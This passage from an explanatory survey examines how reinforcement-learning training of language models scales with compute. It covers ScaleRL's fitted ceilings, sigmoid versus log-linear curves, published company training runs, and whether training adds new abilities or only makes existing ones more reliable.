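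Other choices mostly changed the speed. The ceiling changed little with how the method averages the loss over solutions, how it scales the advantages, or whether it generates 8 or 32 solutions per problem, as long as the total per step stayed the same. PipelineRL, which sends new weights to the generating GPUs even when they are mid-solution, reduced idle time and made training much more efficient. Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it also raises the ceiling. Their main text describes the ceilings as similar and their conference slides list PipelineRL under efficiency, but an appendix counts it among the few choices that shift the ceiling.

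The division between ceiling and speed is also less firm than these results suggest. After combining the best choices into ScaleRL, the researchers undid them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Every ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin, even without the precision fix or with DAPO as the loss. Going back to DAPO mainly lowered the steepness, from 2.01 to 1.77. One possible reason is that the earlier comparisons used runs of only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the baseline became unstable soon after, as more than a tenth of its solutions hit the length limit. The low ceilings fitted to those runs may partly reflect training that was starting to fail, a problem that other parts of the full recipe prevent. The precision fix still helped the larger model. The effects of model size, solution length and batch size are better supported, since they appeared in long, stable runs and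 exceed the margin of error.

### A ceiling for one model and one set of problems

Each of these ceilings applies to a particular model trained on a fixed set of problems. In this study, more compute meant more passes through the same 53,000 problems. Each pass takes about 1,500 GPU-hours, so a standard run of 16,000 GPU-hours makes roughly ten. ScaleRL also permanently drops a problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts, so the supply of useful problems shrinks as training goes on. Khatri and colleagues did not vary the number of problems, so it is unclear whether fresh ones would have raised the 61% ceiling. In a run that mixed maths with programming, each subject followed its own sigmoid, and the programming curve was much gentler (B = 1.09, against 2.05 for maths).

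The ceiling also describes the pass rate on held-out problems from the same collection. In the long runs, scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, rose along with that pass rate. In runs with small batches, however, scores on outside tests stagnated while the held-out pass rate kept improving, so a curve fitted to the held-out problems would not have shown the stagnation.

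### Why a straight line can hide a ceiling

Companies often present their own training runs as log-linear trends. These may still be sigmoids, which are nearly straight around the midpoint, and the slope of the curve shows why. With natural logarithms it is

dR / d ln C = (A − R0) × B × f × (1 − f)

The product f × (1 − f) is largest when f is one half, where it equals one quarter. At the midpoint the curve has therefore stopped getting steeper and has not yet begun to flatten, so its curvature is zero. The tangent there is

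R ≈ (R0 + A) / 2 + (A − R0) × (B / 4) × ln(C / Cmid)

This is a log-linear trend. In the invented run above, it rises by 10.7 points each time GPU-hours double. It differs from the sigmoid by 1.4 points at 2,500 and 10,000 GPU-hours, but is 8 points above it at 20,000. At 40,000, it predicts 78%, while the sigmoid gives 60.5%.

Scores from the middle of a run show this slope, but the slope depends on the product of A − R0 and B, so a low ceiling with a steep climb and a high ceiling with a gentle climb can produce nearly the same line. For example, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.75, a B of 1.42 and a midpoint of 8,260 GPU-hours stays within 0.8 points of the invented run from 2,500 to 10,000 hours. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, chance alone gives each measured score a standard error of up to 0.4 points, and differences between runs add more. Someone with data only from this range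 could hardly tell the two curves apart, yet at 40,000 hours they differ by 10 points.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which studies small language models that play chess. Most of their runs ended before the score flattened, so they fitted log-linear trends, derived from the sigmoid in the same way. They tried to estimate ceilings only for their 20-million-parameter models, the one size whose runs gave enough information.

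### Extrapolating both curves

To compare sigmoid and log-linear curves directly, researchers need to fit both to the first part of a training run and then see which better predicts the rest. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both curves to the scores from the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point total compute was almost twice that of the first 200 steps. They tested the models on three sets of maths problems, one of programming problems and one of planning problems, none of them drawn from the training data.

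Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. Each accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the average score. Both also predicted the maths scores well at up to twice the compute. Predictions for programming and planning were less reliable because scores on these tests fluctuated more during training.

Later in training, the model trained only on maths stayed closer to the log-linear trend, while the one also trained on programming began to level off. For the second model, the sigmoid predicted later scores better on most of the tests, and the log-linear trend overestimated them by a growing margin. Each model was trained only once, so the programming problems may not have caused the difference. A developer could not have told from the quality of the fits at step 200 which curve would predict later scores better.

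The early data only weakly constrained the fitted ceilings. For the maths-only model, the sigmoid gave a ceiling of 100%, the highest value allowed, on both MATH500, a set of maths problems, and LiveCodeBench, the programming test. On LiveCodeBench it put the midpoint at more than a million GPU-hours, although the fitted data covered only a few thousand. For the other model, the LiveCodeBench ceiling was 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in training steps. Cheng, Huang and colleagues therefore warn against reading such values as long-run limits.

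They also offer a theory of why both curves fit. In their mathematical model, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out, and training shifts probability towards strategies that work. They use the same model to explain why coverage rises on some tasks and falls on others. Over a limited range of compute, both a sigmoid and a log-linear trend approximate the resulting score, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range's width. The proof assumes a single training problem and a stage of training when the model has stopped getting better at carrying out strategies. Even if these assumptions hold, the theory only explains why both curves fit well over a short range, and doesn't justify extending either one far beyond it.

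### Larger models and more pre-training

ScaleRL compared only two sizes of model. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. They fitted a power law to the error rate L, the share of problems that a model gets wrong:

log L = −k × log C + E

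This is a power law with a ceiling of 100%, so each tenfold increase in compute divides the error rate by the same factor, 10^k. If one tenfold increase cuts the error rate from 60% to 48%, the next cuts it to 38.4%. The error rate forms a straight line against compute only when both axes are logarithmic, whereas a log-linear trend in the pass rate is straight when only the compute axis is logarithmic.

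The rate k depends on the number of parameters N:

k = Kmax / (1 + N0 / N)

Kmax is the highest rate a model of any size would reach, and N0 is the model size at which the rate is half of Kmax. Larger models learn faster from the same compute, but the advantage grows slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. At small budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the largest one because it completed more training steps for the same compute. A fit to the smaller models predicted the rate of the 72-billion-parameter model well. Equations of the same form also fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

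The evidence for how the rate changes with model size is better than the evidence for a ceiling of 100%. The best Qwen model solved only about 59% of the held-out problems, and a close fit up to that level cannot show that the errors would eventually disappear. In the long ScaleRL run, a power law wrongly predicted that they would. The Qwen models also got better at other sets of maths problems, but they gained little in programming and science, and the larger ones became worse at logic puzzles.

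Tan and colleagues also tested repetition by replacing part of the problem set with repeats while keeping the total amount of practice constant. Going through a smaller set up to 25 times did no significant harm, but with 100 passes the models overfitted, meaning that they learned the particular problems at the expense of performance on new ones. This makes it less likely that repetition alone caused the ceiling in the standard ScaleRL runs, which made about ten passes. However, Tan and colleagues' runs contained far less practice in total, so the question remains open.

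The amount of pre-training also matters. Shen and colleagues pre-trained chess models on records of human games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and this slope had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. Model size had a smaller effect. They found the same pattern in maths when they started reinforcement learning from 14 points in the pre-training of a 1-billion-parameter language model, between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

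Reinforcement learning curves from a weak base model may therefore understate what the same training would do for a strong one. The chess experiments also suggest how to divide a compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For the smallest models, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With little compute, additional pre-training helped more than additional reinforcement learning, but its returns diminished as compute increased. These percentages come from tiny models of a single game, so they are a poor guide to dividing compute for a large language model.

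### Dividing the compute between problems, attempts and steps

A developer who has settled on a model and a problem set still has to decide how to spend the rollouts. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the total as a product:

rollouts = problems per step × attempts per problem × steps

The study used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best division for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Its main experiments used an easy set of problems, which the untrained model solved in 30–60% of attempts, and a hard set, which it solved in at most 6%.

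With 32 problems per step, runs with few attempts per problem improved fastest at first but levelled off earlier than runs with more attempts. The best number of attempts therefore rose with the budget, up to about 512 on the easy problems, and raising it further to 2,048 brought no benefit. Each step at 512 attempts uses 64 times as many rollouts as at 8, so the same budget allows a sixty-fourth as many steps.

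The best score can keep rising with the compute budget after every setting suited to small budgets has plateaued, as it does along the compute frontier in Hex. A single run may therefore plateau because its settings suited a smaller budget. ScaleRL's higher ceiling with larger batches is consistent with this. So are the video game experiments of Zheng and colleagues, in which the best batch size grew as compute to the power 0.39 in Starpilot and 0.26 in Craftax, or by factors of 2.5 and 1.8 for every tenfold increase in compute.

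More attempts help partly because they are more likely to include a rare correct solution. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts include a correct solution in only 15% of cases, while 512 attempts include one in 99%. Cheng, Xie and colleagues also point to interference between problems, where an update that improves the model on one problem can make it worse on another. In runs with few attempts, some problems from the easy set ended with a pass rate near zero. With more attempts, the model improved more evenly across problems. On easy problems, the extra attempts mainly made the model more consistent, while on hard ones they increased the number of problems it could solve at least once in four tries.

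The number of attempts per problem that gave the best average score was lower on the hard set than on the easy set. Very large groups of attempts use much of the compute on problems that the model still cannot solve. Smaller groups allow more training steps, in which the model can improve on problems it already solves some of the time. The number of problems per step mattered less. Changing it moved the score by 1.9% on the easy set, compared with 9.2% for the number of attempts. On the hard set the effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%.

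This study varied the size of the problem set. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts. With 500 problems, 256 attempts worked best, and the run with 512 overfitted and got worse on held-out problems. The number of distinct problems can therefore limit how much compute a run can benefit from, which makes it harder to attribute the ScaleRL ceilings to the model or the method alone.

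### How training needs grow with reasoning depth

All the curves so far hold problem difficulty constant. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the score and measured how much more training a model needs as the problems get harder. They wrote a program that generates logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", followed by four candidate conclusions, only one of which can be proved. The depth D is the number of steps in the longest chain of the proof. The program can produce as many puzzles as needed, so the model, usually Qwen3-4B, was trained on each one only once.

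The number of training steps T needed to reach 90% accuracy followed a power law:

T ∝ D^γ

With only "if–then" rules, the exponent γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of steps needed. The exponent rose as the researchers added "and", "not", "or" and finally rules about everyone, such as "anyone who is a cat is a mammal". With all of these it reached 2.60, so doubling the depth required about six times as many steps. A power law fitted better than an exponential in every case. In Hex, by contrast, the compute needed for perfect play rose exponentially, by a factor of seven for each step in board size.

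This is encouraging for long chains of reasoning, but the range is short because the deepest training puzzles in the full logic had a depth of 14. If deeper puzzles need longer solutions, each training step takes more compute, so total compute rises faster than T.

The exponent γ depended on the training schedule as well as the task. In the logic with "if–then" and "and", γ was 2.36 when the model trained only on puzzles at the target depth, 1.70 when the puzzles covered all depths up to the target, and 1.33 when they became deeper during training. If depth increases fourfold, an exponent of 2.36 implies about 26 times as many training steps, while 1.33 implies about 6 times as many. A better schedule can therefore matter more as the problems get harder.

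In the full logic, models trained on deeper puzzles could solve puzzles deeper than any they had seen, but even the best did no better than guessing at about three times the training depth. After 414 steps of training in the full logic, the average score on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge had risen from 49.4% to 60.1% and was still climbing, whereas with training on the simplest logic it levelled off at about 52%. The plateau thus depended on which puzzles the model practised, even though the supply of new puzzles was unlimited in both cases.

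## Do the companies' own training runs show the same pattern?

The curves AI companies publish from their own training runs also rise over thousands of steps, and Meta and Microsoft both describe the rise as log-linear. These curves are weaker evidence than the controlled studies because the developers either changed the training during the run or left out details needed to interpret the results.

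### Scores and answers grow together

An early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. Over 10,400 training steps, its pass@1 on the AIME 2024 maths contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the current text of *DeepSeek-R1*. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), which summarised the work a month after its release, gives a final pass@1 of 71.0%, a difference of about two of the contest's 30 problems. When the model answered each problem 16 times and DeepSeek counted only the most common answer, the final score was 86.7%.

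DeepSeek rewarded correct answers in the right format and gave no reward for length, yet the model's answers grew steadily longer as it wrote out more intermediate steps, checked them and tried other approaches. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit, and both the score and the average length jumped. A reader who didn't know about the new limit could mistake the jump for a sudden advance in reasoning.

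DeepSeek plots the score against training steps, but a step takes more compute when the answers are longer. For example, if the average answer length grows as the square root of the number of steps, ten times as many steps require about 32 times as many tokens. A score that rises by 15 points for every tenfold increase in steps would still follow a straight line when plotted against tokens on a logarithmic scale, but it would rise by only 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

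Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026), which announced the first model from its Superintelligence Labs, also measures reinforcement learning in steps. On the training problems, pass@1 and pass@16 both grew log-linearly, which Meta takes as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its solutions. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks outside the training data. This result is more useful because a model can partly memorise problems that it practises more than once.

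When Meta trained Muse Spark, it subtracted a penalty for thinking time from the reward. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further. The answers probably shortened because, once the model could solve many of the problems, using fewer tokens raised its reward more than solving a few more problems would have. Training can therefore make a model more efficient as well as more accurate. Because answer length changed, the compute used per step also rose and fell during the run, so a plot that is straight against steps may not be straight against compute.

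### How Microsoft kept a run climbing

Microsoft's June 2026 report *MAI-Thinking-1* describes the training in much more detail. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft trained its base model without any worked examples of step-by-step reasoning from other AI models, so the model had to learn this skill through reinforcement learning.

Microsoft trained three specialist models from the base model: one for maths, science and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model to imitate solutions from all three and finished with a short stage of reinforcement learning. The published curves come from the first two specialists, and the maths and science run was the longest.

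That run drew on more than 5 million problems, about 100 times as many as ScaleRL used. The model first made 16 attempts at a problem. If between 5% and 80% of them were correct, it went on to a full group of 128 attempts, and Microsoft trained on the problem only if the full group's pass rate was between 10% and 80%. This filter removed problems that were too easy or too hard to teach the model much, so the mix of problems changed as the model improved.

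Microsoft started the limit on answer length at 8,000 tokens and doubled it four times, to 128,000. Long answers would have been wasteful early on, when the model was weak and seldom needed them. Microsoft also penalised length, more heavily on easy problems than on hard ones, and dropped the penalty at the final limit.

Another control kept the model's choices varied. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few ways of continuing, so the model explores less. At each step, Microsoft measured how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The next update could raise the probability of unlikely tokens by more if the spread was below a target, and by less if it was above.

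Even so, some runs collapsed. The numerical mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model, which also affected ScaleRL, sometimes built up over a long run until the score dropped suddenly. Restoring an earlier copy of the model often didn't help, because the mismatch had damaged the weights many steps before the score fell.

Microsoft's remedy was a procedure it calls self-distillation. It collected about a million successful solutions from the run, trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate them, and continued reinforcement learning from that copy. The copy learned the skill without inheriting the damaged weights. Solutions from several late stages of the run worked better than solutions from the last stage alone, possibly because they were more varied.

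The same procedure let Microsoft change the base model partway through. When a better one became available, the team trained it on the old model's solutions and continued. A chart in the report marks the restarts, base models and length limits along the curve, and the collapses appear as sudden drops.

### A record of a development programme

Measuring the return to compute under a fixed recipe requires keeping the base model, length limit and learning method the same and varying only the amount of training. Microsoft changed all three as scores rose over the course of its project, so additional training was one of several causes of the improvement in its curve.

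An invented example shows how such changes can produce a straight line. A model scores 45% after 1,000 steps and is about to level off at 47%. The developer doubles the length limit and gets 55% at 2,000 steps, switches to a better base model and gets 65% at 4,000, then doubles the limit again and gets 75% at 8,000. With steps on a logarithmic axis, these scores lie on a straight line that rises 10 points each time the number of steps doubles. But the line doesn't show how either the first or the last recipe scales. More training under the first would have added at most 2 points, and the last might have reached 75% in far fewer steps if the developer had used it from the start.

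Other evidence suggests that the changes Microsoft made do affect results. Longer solutions raised the ceiling in ScaleRL. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tested the effect of the base model and described the results in its research team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter model different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then trained them on a small set of worked examples, and finally put them through identical runs of reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting code after the extra pre-training earned higher rewards after the same number of reinforcement learning steps.

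A chart by training steps also leaves out some of the compute, such as that for pre-training each new base model and for training on the collected solutions at every restart. It also leaves out the extra compute for longer answers, which matters because generating solutions takes up most of the hardware. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips were used only to generate solutions.

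These problems bias the slope in different directions. Improvements to the recipe and the increasing compute used per step make additional compute look more productive than it was. Collapses and weak early base models make it look less productive than it would be for a developer who began with the final recipe. The published slope could therefore overstate or understate the return to compute.

For pre-training, Microsoft separates the two effects. It trained models of different sizes with an earlier recipe, fitted a curve to the results, and calculated that the earlier recipe would need 1.69 times as much compute to match the final one. Microsoft reports no such comparison for reinforcement learning. The Hex frontier also joined many runs into one line, but Jones trained them all by the same method.

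Microsoft may not need a fixed recipe for its own purposes. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes the aim as a repeatable system that can take in better data, rewards and environments as well as more compute. The climb is good evidence that such a system worked for thousands of steps. Extending the line assumes that the team will keep finding improvements at the same rate, which a law about compute alone can't establish.

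### Twenty times more training on the same model

Cursor has published something closer to a controlled comparison. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor built Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pre-trained model it had used for Composer 1. Cursor's later technical report compares the models on three sets of programming tasks: CursorBench, which comes from the company's own engineering work, and two public benchmarks.

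| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2 | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

If the factor of 20 refers to compute, Composer 1.5 gained between 5 and 7 points per tenfold increase. Two models are too few to tell a straight line from the upper part of a sigmoid. Their methods also differed slightly, because Composer 1.5 introduced a technique in which the model summarises its own work so that it can continue past its context limit, the most text it can take into account at once.

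Composer 2 gained another 17 points on CursorBench, but Cursor had changed much more. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and gave it additional pre-training on code before reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 uses the same version of Kimi K2.5, but comparing it with Composer 2 doesn't isolate the effect of further training, because Cursor also added harder tasks, more complex environments and new learning methods.

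*Composer 2 Technical Report* also plots scores on held-out tasks over a single run. Both the average score and the best of several attempts rose steadily. Cursor never trained on the same task twice, so the model could not improve by memorising tasks. But Cursor also changed this recipe during the run, giving more weight to hard tasks later on and occasionally adding rewards to correct bad habits, such as writing long passages of reasoning into code comments.

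The scores in the table also depend on the test software. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual when Cursor ran it with its own tools, while Moonshot reports 73.0%. That difference is nearly as large as the gain from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5. Scores from two companies therefore can't safely be plotted on one curve, even when the benchmark is the same.

### Missing numbers, selected runs and full marks

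Meta's text gives neither the number of steps in the Muse Spark run nor the scores at its start and end. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods among the details that Meta did not disclose. Without the range of steps, a reader can't tell whether the line is only the middle part of a sigmoid. A line that holds over a thousandfold increase in steps would be much stronger evidence about a ceiling than one that holds over a threefold increase. Meta calls the gains predictable, but its text contains no forecast from early in the run to compare with the result. Khatri and colleagues did compare an early forecast with the result, and that comparison is the main reason to trust their curve.

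Companies also choose which runs to publish. All of these curves come from training that led to a released model, and developers had little reason to chart runs that levelled off early or collapsed for good. Several methods in the ScaleRL study broke down when the runs got longer, and Meta describes large-scale reinforcement learning as notoriously unstable. The published curves therefore show that scores can keep rising through a long run, but not how often this happens. *MAI-Thinking-1* is unusual in showing its collapses, though its opening chart smooths the maths and programming curves by averaging each score over three neighbouring points in training.

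MAI-Thinking-1 finished at 97.0% on AIME 2025, missing on average less than one of the 30 problems. With so little room left to improve, any flattening near the end would be weak evidence about the method. Microsoft's second curve uses only a hard subset of the programming test LiveCodeBench, where a model has more room to improve.

Microsoft charts its model's progress in software engineering on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public code, where the finished model scored 73.5%. *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives two reasons to distrust this benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting it after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory, and its scores can understate the differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 73.3% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, but Cursor notes that broader tests such as Terminal-Bench show a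 larger gap between them. A curve on SWE-bench Verified could therefore flatten while the model is still getting better at programming, or start too high because the base model already remembers some of the fixes.

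## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Reinforcement learning might only make a language model more reliable on problems it can already solve occasionally, such as one it solves in one attempt out of 200. If so, however long the training, pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) could not rise above the base model's coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Raising that limit would require a better base model. But reinforcement learning can also teach new abilities, as it did with AlphaZero, which started from random moves and learned to play chess through self-play. If it can do something similar for language models, more of it could keep extending the range of problems they solve.

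### Base models catch up over many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a limit by having models attempt each problem up to hundreds of times, before and after reinforcement learning. For maths, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and for questions about images. As training went on, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved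 at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@1,024. In an invented example, a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 0.5%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.05%. Average pass@1 rises from 15% to 45%, but average pass@1,024 falls from nearly 100% to 70%, because the trained model often fails all 1,024 attempts at the second problem.

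In a talk about the study, Yue and colleagues reported many problems that only the base model solved and very few that only the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise scores at large k. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what current reinforcement learning can achieve, though they think more training, better exploration and tool use might change this.

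Even if the bound is real, most models are far below it. Yue and colleagues compared six learning algorithms, and each left a large gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. The base model's coverage also keeps rising with the number of attempts, so the limit depends on how many attempts are allowed. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-14B-Base solves 16% of the problems with one attempt, 51% with 16, 76% with 256 and 90% with 1,024. A model could improve for a long time before reaching the higher limits.

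### When a problem gives a training signal

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. The probability that a group gives a training signal, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, derive it, is

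1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

For a group of 16 attempts:

| Success rate p | All attempts fail | Group gives a signal | Average number of groups until the first signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0015% | 99.997% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 85% | 15% | 7 |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 63 |

A standard ScaleRL run makes about ten passes through its problems, with 16 attempts at each problem per pass. If the chance p of solving a problem in one attempt stays at 0.001, the model has only a 15% chance of solving it even once during training. In a test with 1,024 attempts, it would have a 64% chance. Such a problem can therefore count towards the base model's coverage while contributing almost nothing to training. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the model's behaviour and may lower p further, and without a success there is no reward to counteract this. This could produce the pattern that Yue and colleagues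 found even if there is no fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can teach.

Self-play in board games has less trouble getting started than reinforcement learning on language models. Even two players who move at random finish some of their games with a winner, and each of those games produces a training signal. A language model that wrote random tokens would practically never reach a correct answer. In their talk, Yue and colleagues estimated the number of possible actions at about 10^768 for Go and 10^10,000 for language models. Pre-training makes the first rewards possible because the model starts out writing sensible text, but it also confines the search to solutions the model already tends to write.

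The calculation assumes that p is constant, which is too pessimistic when practice on easier problems helps with harder ones. Larger groups also help, since a problem with p = 0.001 gives a signal 40% of the time with 512 attempts.

### Coverage can rise as well as fall

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, challenged the idea of a fixed limit. They trained for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reported that the trained model solved problems that the base model never did. Both results can be right, because coverage gains depend on the task. In tests with 1,024 attempts per problem, Cheng and colleagues found, in line with *ProRL*, that large gains generally occur where the base model's coverage is low. These are the results for the Qwen3-14B model that they trained only on maths:

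| Test | pass@1, base | pass@1, trained | pass@1,024, base | pass@1,024, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The losses in maths are small. On MATH500, coverage fell by six problems out of 500. On AIME 2024, the trained model failed to solve two problems that the base model had solved, but in 1,024 attempts the base model had solved one only three times and the other once. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved two problems that the base model had not, one of them only once. Cheng and colleagues calculate that chance would produce a difference at least this large half the time. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with the same maths training, lost a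 little coverage on all three maths sets, at most two problems on each AIME set and two on MATH500.

BoxNet, in which a model plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets, is better evidence of a real change. Coverage rose from 34% to 51% after training on maths alone, and to 67% in a version that also trained on programming. Gemma's coverage rose too, from 16% to 30%, although its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. The first result implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate below 0.3%, so luck can't explain the change. Formatting doesn't seem to explain it either. In the pair of answers that Cheng and colleagues compared, both plans were in the required format, but the earlier one delivered only one of the three boxes.

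Training can also remove a model's ability to solve a problem. The Qwen base model solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on maths and programming, the model never solved it, because every program it wrote ran out of time. On another problem, its successes rose from 0 to 74. Overall, this training added 12 programming problems to the model's coverage and removed 22, while pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. Most of that rise must therefore come from greater reliability on problems that both versions could solve.

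### Fewer strategies, some of them new

To investigate these shifts, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in 16 solutions from each model to each of 240 questions. A language model described the strategy in each solution and grouped those that used the same main idea. After training, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. One question required finding occurrences of one text pattern near occurrences of another. All 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, a faster method.

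The 12.7% is weak evidence of new strategies because 16 solutions are a small sample. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples, so a second set of 16 base solutions would also contain some strategies absent from the first. The evidence for the fall in variety is stronger because it compares equal numbers of solutions from both models.

Rising coverage doesn't prove that a model has learned new strategies either. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, the set of strategies never changes, but coverage in N attempts still rises if training pushes the frequency of enough rare but valid strategies well above one in N. Coverage falls if training suppresses them. Whether it rises or falls depends on whether the strategies that work on the training problems also work on the test problems.

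### Extending coverage with a little outside help

Cai and colleagues tried to provide a learning signal on problems where ordinary training provides none. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times to find those it rarely or never solved. A stronger model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and they trained the original model to imitate those solutions. They then trained it with GRPO on a set of problems chosen to include hard ones as well as enough that it could sometimes solve.

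Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three maths tests, this curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before.

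Some of the 226 problems may have changed status by luck, since a problem with a success rate near 1 in 256 can easily be unsolved in one test and solved in the next. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned step-by-step reasoning from a stronger model, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. The test conditions may have lowered its scores, in which case training could have helped by adapting the model to those conditions. Ordinary training also sometimes worked, raising Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

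The experiment supports the idea that a few dozen worked solutions can make problems learnable through reinforcement learning. But the missing ideas may have come from the stronger model, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning found them. Cai and colleagues also didn't report a version without the worked solutions, so we can't tell how much the choice of practice problems contributed.

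### What training changes inside a model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for new abilities in a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates that activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of text. They used the same set of features for 13 stages of training, so they could track how strongly each one responded as a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned maths.

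Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly near the model's output. Those that grew stronger responded to things like arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. When the researchers strengthened these features in the untrained model, its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. They summarise the effect as about 80% of the gain from training. But this score counted an answer only if the model marked it in the required way. When answers were counted regardless of marking, the untrained model scored 27.5% and the trained one 30.8%. This short run mostly taught the model to present its answer so that the verifier would find it. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps, so a steep early rise in a training curve may partly reflect a model learning the answer format.

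In a longer run, accuracy regardless of marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps. Du and colleagues also found features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%. Strengthening them in the untrained model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. Formatting therefore does not explain all of the gain, even for a small model.

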